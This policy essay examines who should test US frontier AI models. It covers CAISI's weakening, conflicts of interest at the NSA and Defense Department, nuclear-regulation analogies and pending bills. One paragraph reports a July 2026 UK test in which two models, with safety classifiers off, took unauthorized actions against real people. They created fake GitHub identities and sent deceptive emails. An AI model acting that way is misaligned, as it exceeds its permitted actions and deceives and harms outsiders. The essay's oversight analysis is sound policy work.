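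CAISI had more experience evaluating models than any other civilian office in the government. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credits it with a public record of more than forty evaluations, though "public" is probably too generous, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency. Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI. In Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, called its absence "hard to ignore".

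A week after the order, news broke that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public learns. CAISI still tested Fable's safeguards in June and did further work on GPT-5.6 before that model's general release.

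After the reported pause, CAISI also announced an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. If the pause applied only to American models, the public would learn about the weaknesses of foreign models but not American ones. One assessment isn't enough to establish that this is the policy, but selective disclosure is the pattern to expect from an office meant to help American companies win.

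By October, the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Commerce had hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, as the center's director in April and removed him after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center receives $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research.

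The center has also moved closer to the president. The administration planned to transfer three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that political staff might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the center more influence and money, and both could happen. The underlying weakness, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, is that Congress has not written parts of CAISI's role into law. An administration can therefore reorganize the center without a vote in Congress.

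### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does much the same work with about eight times the budget. The British government founded it in 2023 without giving it legal power to demand a model, so it too depends on the companies' consent. Its researchers study whether models can help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, how strong their safeguards are, and the risk that people lose control of them. This research is much broader than the hacking tests in Executive Order 14409.

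Military and intelligence agencies contribute expertise to the institute but do not run it or choose which models it examines. It works with the Defence Ministry's research laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The institute is much less separate from efforts to promote AI, because its parent ministry is also responsible for attracting AI investment. In February 2025, the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

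The institute can examine models with their protections off, which led to an embarrassing accident in July 2026. Its testers gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off key safety classifiers. The models then took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. A civilian examiner can evidently be careless too. But the institute told the public what had happened, including each model's count, and Americans can't currently expect that much disclosure from their own reviewers.

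### What else the American examiners want

Each of the American bodies has another job that could affect its judgment of a model.

| Body | Part in examining models | Other interest |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Classified tests; its director designates covered models | Uses hacking ability to spy on foreign networks |
| Rest of the Defense Department | Consulted on designations | Buys frontier models and wants them quickly |
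| Treasury | Helps lead the framework; runs the clearinghouse | Protects banks, but also wants growth and investment |
| CISA | Helps lead the framework | Few beyond defense, but has lost a third of its staff |
| Commerce | Consulting role; houses CAISI | Promotes American AI companies |

The NSA's conflict is the most serious because it concerns the ability the agency tests. An agency that discovers a flaw in widely used software can report it to be fixed or keep it secret and use it. Since 2017, the government has had a published procedure for choosing between the two. Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security take part in the decision, though the NSA runs the secretariat.

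History gives some reason for worry. According to press reports, the NSA exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In May, attackers used the same flaw to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

A frontier model could find many such flaws in a month. Section 3(b) allows for "use" restrictions on the models that companies submit, so the framework may forbid the NSA to use them in its own operations during the review, but nobody outside the briefings can tell whether it does. Such a restriction would show, more than anything else in the secret text, whether the 30 days are only for inspection or also give the NSA a head start in using the models.

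The Defense Department's interest as a buyer is more mixed. An air force has good reason to find out whether a model fails under pressure. But NSPM-11 directed national security agencies to adopt frontier models quickly, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as meeting "surging demand". The department also spent most of 2026 in court against Anthropic. A company in that position would understandably wonder whether examiners from the same department would assess its next model fairly.

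Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was open about the center's aims when he renamed it in June 2025. He complained that governments had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". He promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The center's description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists both testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In August 2026, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, the government's program to use AI to speed up research (NIST, 2026).

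Of the three lead agencies, CISA comes closest to having a single purpose, so it is the least conflicted, but it is also likely to have the least influence because it has been weakened. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut CISA's staff, forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, and proposed a further budget cut of $700 million.

In October 2026, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton's job there is to coordinate efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. As intelligence director, Clayton also oversees the agencies that use AI for spying, including the NSA, so the same official is now involved in both promoting the technology and using it in secret.

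### How far this repeats the AEC's conflict

Commerce most resembles the old AEC, which promoted reactors while regulating their safety. CAISI is a small testing office inside a department whose main business is helping industry, much like the Regulatory Division inside the AEC. But the AEC developed reactors itself and could refuse to license them, while Commerce builds no frontier models and CAISI has no similar power to refuse. A biased CAISI could still do harm by falsely reassuring buyers, who give weight to a favorable report from a government laboratory.

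The NSA's position is closer to that of ERDA, which oversaw the safety of its own weapons plants. Such an agency knows its subject thoroughly but has to weigh safety against a mission it cares about more. The AEC's bias, if it had one, was toward approving reactors. The NSA might be too quick to approve a model it wants to use, or it might favor a long delay before anyone else gets it.

Spreading the job across agencies might let these interests check one another. Commerce would object if the NSA held a model back for its own convenience, and the NSA would object if Commerce rushed to release a dangerous one. That works only if the agency that loses a dispute can appeal. Disputes now end in secret in the White House, where officials have political interests of their own. After the June export order, according to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff,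 Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to reopen access, while another White House official pushed for terms friendlier to the industry. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing.

Resources are also more unbalanced than in 1974, when the AEC spent about six dollars on civilian reactor development for each dollar on regulation. The Pentagon's AI Arsenal plan alone would cost nearly 3,000 times CAISI's annual budget. This comparison is rough because the NSA's spending on model tests is secret and could be many times CAISI's, but the public will not see the NSA's findings.

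### Who has the knowledge to run the tests

Those who want security agencies to lead can reply that civilians are not competent to do this work. An examiner can't judge a model's answer about a nuclear trigger without knowing the correct one, and the law restricts that knowledge to people with clearances. Judging whether a model could get into a military network or match a foreign intelligence service also requires restricted knowledge. An examiner without it might pass a dangerous model, or raise a false alarm over one that only repeats textbook material.

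This argument is close to decisive for nuclear weapons but weaker for other risks. Much of the science relevant to biological weapons is in open journals, and CAISI's mission already includes unclassified tests of biological and chemical dangers. Companies and the British institute measure hacking ability with realistic targets that contain no state secrets. Test questions must stay confidential so that developers don't train on them, but a civilian office can keep them confidential without classifying them.

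The agency that knows the secrets also doesn't need to have the final say. The National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Claude on nuclear questions in 2024 and later helped Anthropic develop a classifier to detect dangerous ones, but it did not take charge of the model's release. The 1974 Act dealt with a similar problem by requiring ERDA to supply research services that the NRC asked for.

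Relying on a security agency's expertise has caused problems for NIST before. In 2006 it published a standard that included an NSA method for generating the random numbers used in encryption. Outside researchers showed in 2007 that the method could contain a hidden back door. Documents leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had put one there, and NIST withdrew its recommendation. A civilian examiner therefore needs enough cleared specialists of its own to question what the security agencies give it, which would be hard to afford on $10 million a year.

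The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch an error. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict work for outside customers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

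These centers would be independent of the developers, who would not be paying them, but much less independent of the military, because the Defense Department sponsors the ones the Federation names. The proposal would catch honest mistakes better than the present system does, but it would be less effective if the NSA wanted to keep a useful tool to itself.

### Has voluntary review become licensing?

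Critics with very different politics think the administration has in effect begun licensing frontier AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the case at length, relying mainly on the June export order against Anthropic and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that followed. It argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that after seeing what happened to Anthropic, no developer could regard a request from the administration as optional.

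The administration answers that Section 3(c) should be read literally and that no company needs permission. Comparing the review with an actual license shows where each side is right.

| | NRC license for a reactor | Review of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | Operating without a license is illegal | None |
| Criteria | Published regulations | Secret |
| Penalty for going ahead anyway | Fines, shutdown or prosecution | None in the order, but officials have other powers |
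| Challenge to a decision | Hearings, then a federal court | No published procedure |

Legally, then, this is not licensing, but a developer under pressure may still be worse off than a reactor owner, who knows the rules and can appeal. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example that nothing in the public text would prevent: an administration secretly names its own party's national committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leaves out the other party's.

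The evidence for licensing in practice comes from two cases within a month, both before the framework was complete. They show that the government was controlling releases in June and July, but not that it has controlled every release since. If a developer declined a review, released its model anyway and suffered no retaliation, that would be clear evidence against licensing in practice. Without a public record of who has submitted what, outsiders may not find out if that happens.

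The critics also disagree about the remedy. Thierer objects to the burden on developers, while the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model but wants Congress to set the conditions. Publishing the rules would address many of the Center's objections but few of Thierer's.

### Civilian lead, security lead or division by risk

A civilian lead would put one agency outside the military and intelligence services in charge of every examination. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill along these lines, argues that the work belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". Most users of frontier models are civilians, and they have an interest in failures that the NSA does not study. Support crosses party lines, and Senator Budd, a Republican, urged more research by CAISI in *CAISI Letter* (2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers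 to give the center more money.

The industry's enthusiasm for a civilian examiner should make the public a little suspicious, because companies may expect it to be gentler. It would be clear that civilian leadership had failed if a weapons laboratory found a serious danger in a model the civilian agency had already cleared. Industry capture would take longer to notice. The agency might publish critical reports on Chinese models year after year and never delay the release of an American one, while its best testers left for the companies they had tested.

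A security agency could lead the examination, which is roughly the present arrangement for hacking. It would bring expertise, secure buildings and quick access to intelligence about enemies. This would make most sense if the main danger were a foreign attack within weeks. But Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, warns that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. A model can be rated safe on every hacking test and still give dangerous medical advice or help make a toxin.

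If a security agency led the reviews, failure would be harder to see because the evidence is classified, but there would still be signs. Software makers might learn of a flaw from an attack, then discover that reviewers had found it months earlier. Officials might apply covered designations mostly to companies that had quarreled with the Pentagon. If officials kept holding models for the full 30 days while the clearinghouse distributed few repairs, the public could reasonably conclude that the reviews were serving someone other than them.

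The remaining choice is to divide the work by type of risk and give each part to the body that knows most about it:

| Risk | Likely examiner |
|---|---|
| Help with nuclear weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Attacks on military and intelligence networks | NSA |
| Attacks on hospitals, banks and utilities | CISA, with CAISI |
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | CAISI, with cleared government laboratories |
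| A model acting against its operators' wishes | CAISI |

Dividing the review among agencies uses the government's knowledge well and keeps the secrets where they already are. Its weakness is that a general model's abilities are not separate. The July accident at the British institute involved hacking, deception and a failure of control, and under this table three agencies could each have treated it as another's responsibility. Separate reviews could also delay a release. Three 30-day reviews, run one after another, would take three months, about the lag between the frontier and the best open-weight model. The arrangement would have visibly failed if two agencies gave contradictory verdicts on one model, or if after an accident each agency produced a report showing that its own tests had gone well.

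The best way to assign the testing is by risk, but someone has to combine the results and answer for the decision. A civilian agency is the better choice for that, because security agencies can share their knowledge with it, while the NSA cannot set aside its own interest in using a model that is good at hacking. As of late 2026, CAISI could not take on the role, because it has an acting director, $10 million in funding and staff who answer informally to the White House.

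## Which parts of the regulator–developer split transfer to AI

The United States has no civilian agency strong enough to combine the test results on a frontier model and take responsibility for the resulting decision, so Congress would have to create one. The usual template is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear technology without promoting it. Most of that arrangement works without distinguishing civilian work from weapons work, so the regulator–developer split is more likely to transfer to AI than the civil–weapons split. Congress could recreate some parts of the arrangement through legislation alone, but others depended on facts about uranium and reactors.

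### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with many uses, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about its risks far more than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison has uses that don't depend on AI and nuclear technology being similar.

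Some of the works borrow concepts such as deterrence, which can help describe both the differences and the similarities between two rivalries. Others draw warnings from nuclear history. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan for international control partly because it thought the plan would lock in America's lead, and a rival could object to an AI treaty for the same reason. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously debated handing their most powerful technology to an international body.

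The conclusion partly reflects how Hatz chose the works. The review excluded works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case closely and works that made no recommendations for AI, so it was less likely to include outright skeptics. But the point about warnings still holds. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ, a legislator is better off knowing that before copying it.

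Hatz found the works on domestic safety rules "quite optimistic". Several propose a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers or respond to incidents. One would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a set level, as nuclear regulators do. Others would let private auditors check a company's management and security while public officials run the tests that matter most for safety.

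### Eight pieces of the design

The design people associate with 1974 took about 25 years to develop. Congress introduced reactor licenses and hearings in 1954. In 1974 it added a separate agency, the NRC, and the research office, but left out the weapons plants. The NRC began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978.

| Piece | What it depended on | Does it transfer to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to promote the industry | A decision by Congress | Yes |
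| Own statute, budget and staff | Congress, and a president who respects the statute | Yes, but it protects less than it once seemed to |
| Own research office | An established science and access to the developer's equipment | Yes, though the science is immature |
| License before operation | Designs that change slowly | Partly: license the developer and review major new models |
| Inspectors on site | A small number of sites | Yes, at developers |
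| Public records and hearings | Mostly unclassified technology | Records mostly, hearings partly |
| Licensing by material held | A material that people can weigh | No |
| Weapons facilities outside the regulator's reach | Separate facilities and products | No |

### The pieces Congress could copy directly

Removing the regulator's duty to promote the industry is the easiest change, because it needs no measuring instrument. Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI companies, would take only a law. The new regulator should still count the benefits patients lose if it holds back a model that would have helped doctors find tumors, but it shouldn't have a stake in the industry's growth.

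A statute of its own would make the regulator harder to reorganize. Wellock and Boyle describe how the NRC survived an effort to dismantle it in the early 1980s, while CAISI was renamed twice in 16 months. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill from Rep. Obernolte's office in June, opens with a section on the center, so at least one Republican supports writing it into law.

An AI regulator should be easy to fund. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, while Congress decides how much the agency may spend. A fee of 0.05 percent on the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 would raise about $360 million, or 36 times CAISI's annual budget. Congress would have to set the fee in law so that a company could not withhold it after an unwelcome finding.

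The research office is harder to copy because it depends on an established science. From 1978, the NRC paid for experiments at a small reactor on the Energy Department's site in Idaho. Operators simulated a broken cooling pipe and compared the results with the predictions of the computer models used in licensing. Engineers in the 1970s disagreed about how likely a meltdown was, but they knew what one would look like and which instruments would detect it.

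AI examiners have less established methods to rely on than reactor examiners did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the main requirements in one proposed federal framework, including severe-risk tests and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that models become too capable for the standard tests, testers often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the system. A research office is therefore more urgent for AI than it was for reactors, and Congress should fund it long before any license depends on its work.

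### Licenses, inspectors and public records

A reactor takes years to build on a known site, so the NRC can decide whether to license it before it poses any danger. An AI model can cause harm as soon as its developer starts testing it, as OpenAI's unreleased model did in the Hugging Face breach. A license that a company needs only for public release comes too late to prevent such accidents.

Frequent updates are a bigger problem. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days and its successor after another 69, while a reactor can run for decades with the same basic design. NRC rules suggest one way around this. A plant's owner may change the plant without prior approval if the change would raise the risk of an accident no more than minimally, but must keep records for inspectors. An AI regulator could similarly license the developer and its safety procedures, review a model in full only if it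 crossed a set level of ability, and allow smaller updates as long as the developer gave notice.

The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can usually predict what a new pump will do, whereas developers find out what extra training has done to a model mostly by testing it afterward. The regulator would therefore have to require a standard set of tests after every update, even when it did not review the results before release.

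A license also gives the regulator something specific to suspend. In March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because a computer program had miscalculated how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake. The owners knew what the fault was, and could restart once they had either reinforced the pipes or shown that they were strong enough. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 gave no such details.

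On-site inspection transfers well because so few companies build frontier models. The NRC usually stations two or more resident inspectors at a power plant. They have free access to the plant and are moved after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. At an AI company, resident examiners could read training records, watch safety tests and hear from worried employees months before a release. They would learn much less at a data center, where they would mainly see machines running.

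The White House has already moved partway toward a regulator–developer split. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired by a developer depends on that developer for the next contract, unlike a Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspector.

The NRC publishes license applications, inspection reports and much of its correspondence, but withholds trade secrets and security details. An AI regulator could likewise publish its findings and keep the test questions confidential. The White House has kept even the rules of its own review secret, although Democrats have kept pressing for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

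Hearings are harder to transfer to AI. The law grants them to people whose interests a reactor license may affect, and the NRC generally presumes that this includes anyone living within about 50 miles. AI models have no equivalent of nearby residents, so Congress would have to decide who may object. If it included every user, a single hearing could take longer than the model stays in use.

### The two pieces that do not transfer

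Nuclear licensing relies heavily on quantities. A civilian plant falls into the strictest security class if it holds at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or at least 2 kilograms of plutonium. An AI regulator can use compute to decide which companies to visit, but no quantity of chips or model weights shows that a model is dangerous. The regulator would have to base its safeguards on test results, which are less certain than the mass of nuclear material and easier to dispute.

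Leaving the weapons plants out of the regulator–developer split had poor results even in nuclear work. For decades, the Energy Department and its predecessors judged the safety of their own plants, largely in secret. In June 1989, federal agents raided the department's Rocky Flats plant in Colorado to investigate environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty. Cleaning up the former weapons sites will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

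By then Congress had lost patience with the department supervising itself. In 1988 it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts have clearances and can enter the weapons plants. The board cannot give orders, but when it makes a formal recommendation, the Energy Secretary has to accept or reject it publicly.

For AI, the exclusion would also leave civilians exposed. A fault in a machine that shapes bomb cores has no bearing on a power station, but if the armed forces and a hospital run the same weights, a fault that soldiers find is probably also in the hospital's copy. A civilian regulator with no access to military findings would not hear about it. A version of the safety board for military AI would be a better starting point than the 1974 exclusion. It could inspect classified systems without controlling them and warn the civilian regulator about faults in the shared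 model.

### Did the NRC slow nuclear power?

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC in Executive Order 14300, blaming the agency for the decline of nuclear construction. According to the order, companies completed 133 of the civilian reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those the NRC has authorized since then have entered commercial operation.

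The timing does not fit the accusation very well. Reactor orders were already collapsing when the NRC opened in January 1975. Demand for electricity had stopped growing as fast as utilities expected, and borrowing had become expensive. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, then ordered no more for decades. The two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, got their license in February 2012, but the second did not enter service until April 2024. Most of that delay came from unfinished designs, construction mistakes and the bankruptcy of the main contractor.

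Still, the NRC bears some of the blame. It changed many requirements after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and owners of half-built plants had to redo finished work. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. The NRC has moved faster more recently. In December 2025, it finished the safety review for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, nine months ahead of the original schedule.

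A regulator with no duty to promote the technology gets blamed for accidents but seldom for products that never appear, so it has reason to be slow. That bias would do more harm in AI, where a model may be obsolete within a few months. Congress could counter it with deadlines, but the regulator would need enough staff to meet them without turning the review into a formality.

### Was it too close to the industry?

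Other critics think the NRC has been too accommodating, and their best example is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In fall 2001, the NRC's staff drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down by December 31 so that its owner could check the reactor vessel's lid for cracks. The owner wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the spring, and the two sides settled on February 16.

During that shutdown, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the lid. Only a steel lining about a centimeter thick held back the high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to save the owner money. The resident inspectors had not caught the damage either.

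The Davis-Besse nuclear plant shows that formal separation has limits. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power and kept its own staff on site, but it relied on the owner for information and was reluctant to impose a costly shutdown on limited evidence. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, with much larger sums at stake. Its examiners would need to run their own tests as well as read the company's.

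Rasser answers the fear of capture by pointing to the shutdown of Fable and Mythos as an example of what can happen without an agency. In Rasser's view, a system is already captured when private, unchecked claims decide public outcomes. The argument is persuasive on the need for a procedure, but it doesn't show that an agency would resist pressure, so Rasser wants Congress to add specific safeguards against capture.

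### The NRC's independence since 2025

The NRC's legal independence has proved weaker than the 1974 Act suggests. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without citing any of the grounds the law allows. A month earlier, the Supreme Court had let Trump keep members of two other independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals. Since February 2025, an executive order has required independent agencies, including the NRC, to send their major rules to the White House for review.

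Executive Order 14300 gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, requires it to rewrite its regulations and reconsider its radiation standards, and calls for staff cuts, though the staff who license new reactors may grow. It would also shrink the NRC's committee of outside safety experts to the legal minimum. Supporters can reasonably say that elected officials should be able to change a slow agency's priorities. The deadline is a sensible reform by itself, but it is riskier when combined with staff cuts and the dismissal of a commissioner.

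The administration also has ways to get reactors built without the NRC. A companion order lets the Energy Department authorize privately built test reactors, with a goal of having at least three reach a self-sustaining chain reaction by July 4, 2026. Another order requires the Army to start operating a reactor at a domestic base by the end of September 2028.

Such reactors can later reach the civilian market by a shorter route. If the Energy or Defense Department has tested a design and shown that it works safely, Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to review only the risks from new civilian uses, not those the department has already addressed. Using another agency's test data saves time and is often reasonable, but this rule also stops the NRC from correcting that agency's mistakes.

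A similar rule for AI would let the Pentagon's approval of a model settle most of the civilian review. But the Pentagon might test thoroughly for leaks of secret data and hardly at all for bad medical advice. The civilian regulator could still examine a hospital's use of the model, but it would have to accept the Pentagon's judgment of the model's general abilities.

The lesson of 2025 for designing an AI regulator is to rely less on fixed terms for commissioners. Published inspection reports, a right of appeal to the courts and a duty to send findings directly to Congress are harder for a president to undo by dismissing one commissioner.

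### The proposals now before Congress

The three main bills under debate are the SAFE AI Act, drafted by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act; and Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The older Hawley–Blumenthal bill, from September 2025, would set up a testing program in the Energy Department.

Companies have made proposals too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation a month after Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a standards body modeled on FINRA, which American brokerages fund to police themselves under government supervision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned plan from November, borrows most openly from nuclear regulation.

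| Proposal | Who would examine models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | No deployment unless the developer complies with the program |
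| FINRA-style body | An industry-funded body, up to 30 days before release | Voluntary at first, later a condition of US deployment |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the companies | Government can block risky training |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators who need no license | Only if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| *Safety and Security Framework* | Federal examiners inside the companies | Sets required safeguards, with no explicit power to block |
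| Rasser's review agency | A new agency with its own statute | Emergency remedies in proportion to the problem |

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator would have a statute and real powers, but it would be part of a department that promotes the industry. The bills therefore leave out the separation of regulator from promoter, which is the easiest of the eight pieces to copy.

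Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. But apart from the emergency power to halt a model, most of it would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace of the past year, Anthropic would release about seven versions of Fable in that time.

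The FRONTIER Act began as a lighter bill. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version would require companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. These duties apply to the company, which suits fast-changing models better than licensing each model separately. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, so auditors might check only whether a company had followed its own plan.

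The Hawley–Blumenthal bill makes the opposite choice about expertise by putting approvals in the Energy Department. The department has weapons scientists with security clearances and some of the government's best computers, so it could start testing quickly. But it is also the successor of ERDA, runs the weapons program and leads the Genesis Mission. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* predicts that industry and civil-liberties advocates will object to putting approvals there instead of in a new independent commission. Doing so would come close to rebuilding the AEC, although the department does not sell a frontier model. The bill partly addresses this problem by giving the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent framework to Congress.

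Copying FINRA's structure for AI would raise a different problem, because the companies would pay their examiner. The Council on Foreign Relations article, written by former AI officials from the NSA and NIST and a colleague, compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. It proposes that neutral funders pay for writing the standards, while companies contribute to shared testing equipment. It also notes that FINRA's examinations have never produced national security secrets, whereas an AI examiner's work would produce them almost immediately and attract foreign spies.

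Amodei's plan and Anthropic's leaked bill differ surprisingly, given that both come from the same company. The plan calls for risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may take over the development of its successors. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Because reactors do not design better reactors, nuclear licensing has no equivalent of that limit.

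Under the leaked bill, the government would have to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model, whereas a reactor's owner has to show that the plant is safe before getting a license. Who has the burden of proof matters more than how long a review lasts. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later agreed to rewrite.

The idea that AI companies should write their own rules has few supporters outside the industry. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that includes ARI urged senators to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits.

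Of these proposals, only the unsigned framework clearly covers military AI. It would require documented risk assessments and independent testing before the armed forces use AI in high-risk missions, and it would require contractors to report known risks and serious incidents to the government. It does not specify who would do the testing. If the Pentagon chose the testers, the arrangement could resemble the one at the weapons plants before 1988.

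The framework also includes a common hazard scale, to be ready within six months and modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and on biosafety levels for laboratories. Biosafety levels are the more promising basis because they depend on what an organism can do and how researchers handle it, which is closer to the problem with an AI model. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a building holds. NIST, the national laboratories and several other groups of agencies would write the scale together, but the framework names no one to settle their disagreements.

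Other lawmakers have focused on emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain cases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers. These powers would give a decision like the one in June 2026 a stronger legal basis, but officials would still need a trusted test to know when to use them.

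Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, will largely make the choice. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### One model goes through the review

Suppose Congress copies the NRC as closely as it can, and a company applies to release a new model that a hospital chain and the Pentagon have both agreed to buy. The regulator is civilian, has its own laboratory and on-site examiners, and can call on the security agencies for classified tests. The deadlines in this example are invented but fairly strict.

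| Days | What happens | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company files its test results and safety plan | Regulator sees everything; the public sees a summary |
| 1–10 | Regulator checks the filing and sets a provisional hazard level | On-site examiners add what they saw during training |
| 11–40 | Regulator tests for biological and chemical dangers and loss of control; security agencies run nuclear and hacking tests | Regulator's cleared staff see all the results; the company learns what it has to fix |
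| 41–55 | Company improves its safeguards; examiners repeat the failed tests | As before |
| 56–70 | Outsiders object in writing, and the regulator holds a short hearing | The public sees the findings without the test questions; a cleared hearing officer sees the rest |
| 71–75 | Regulator grants the license, with conditions | The public sees the decision and the reasons |

The hospitals get the model on day 75. The Pentagon can install it on day 0, because the 1974 pattern leaves military facilities outside the regulator's authority. Pentagon policy is also to adopt new models without delay. The military therefore gets the model first, with less testing, and may connect it to weapons.

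The civilian review could stall first during the classified tests. If the NSA has other priorities, or wants to keep a newly discovered hacking technique to itself, a civilian regulator can do little on day 40 except wait. Congress could require the NSA to answer by day 40 and let the regulator decide alone if it doesn't. That would keep the review moving, but the regulator would sometimes approve a model without the most expert opinion.

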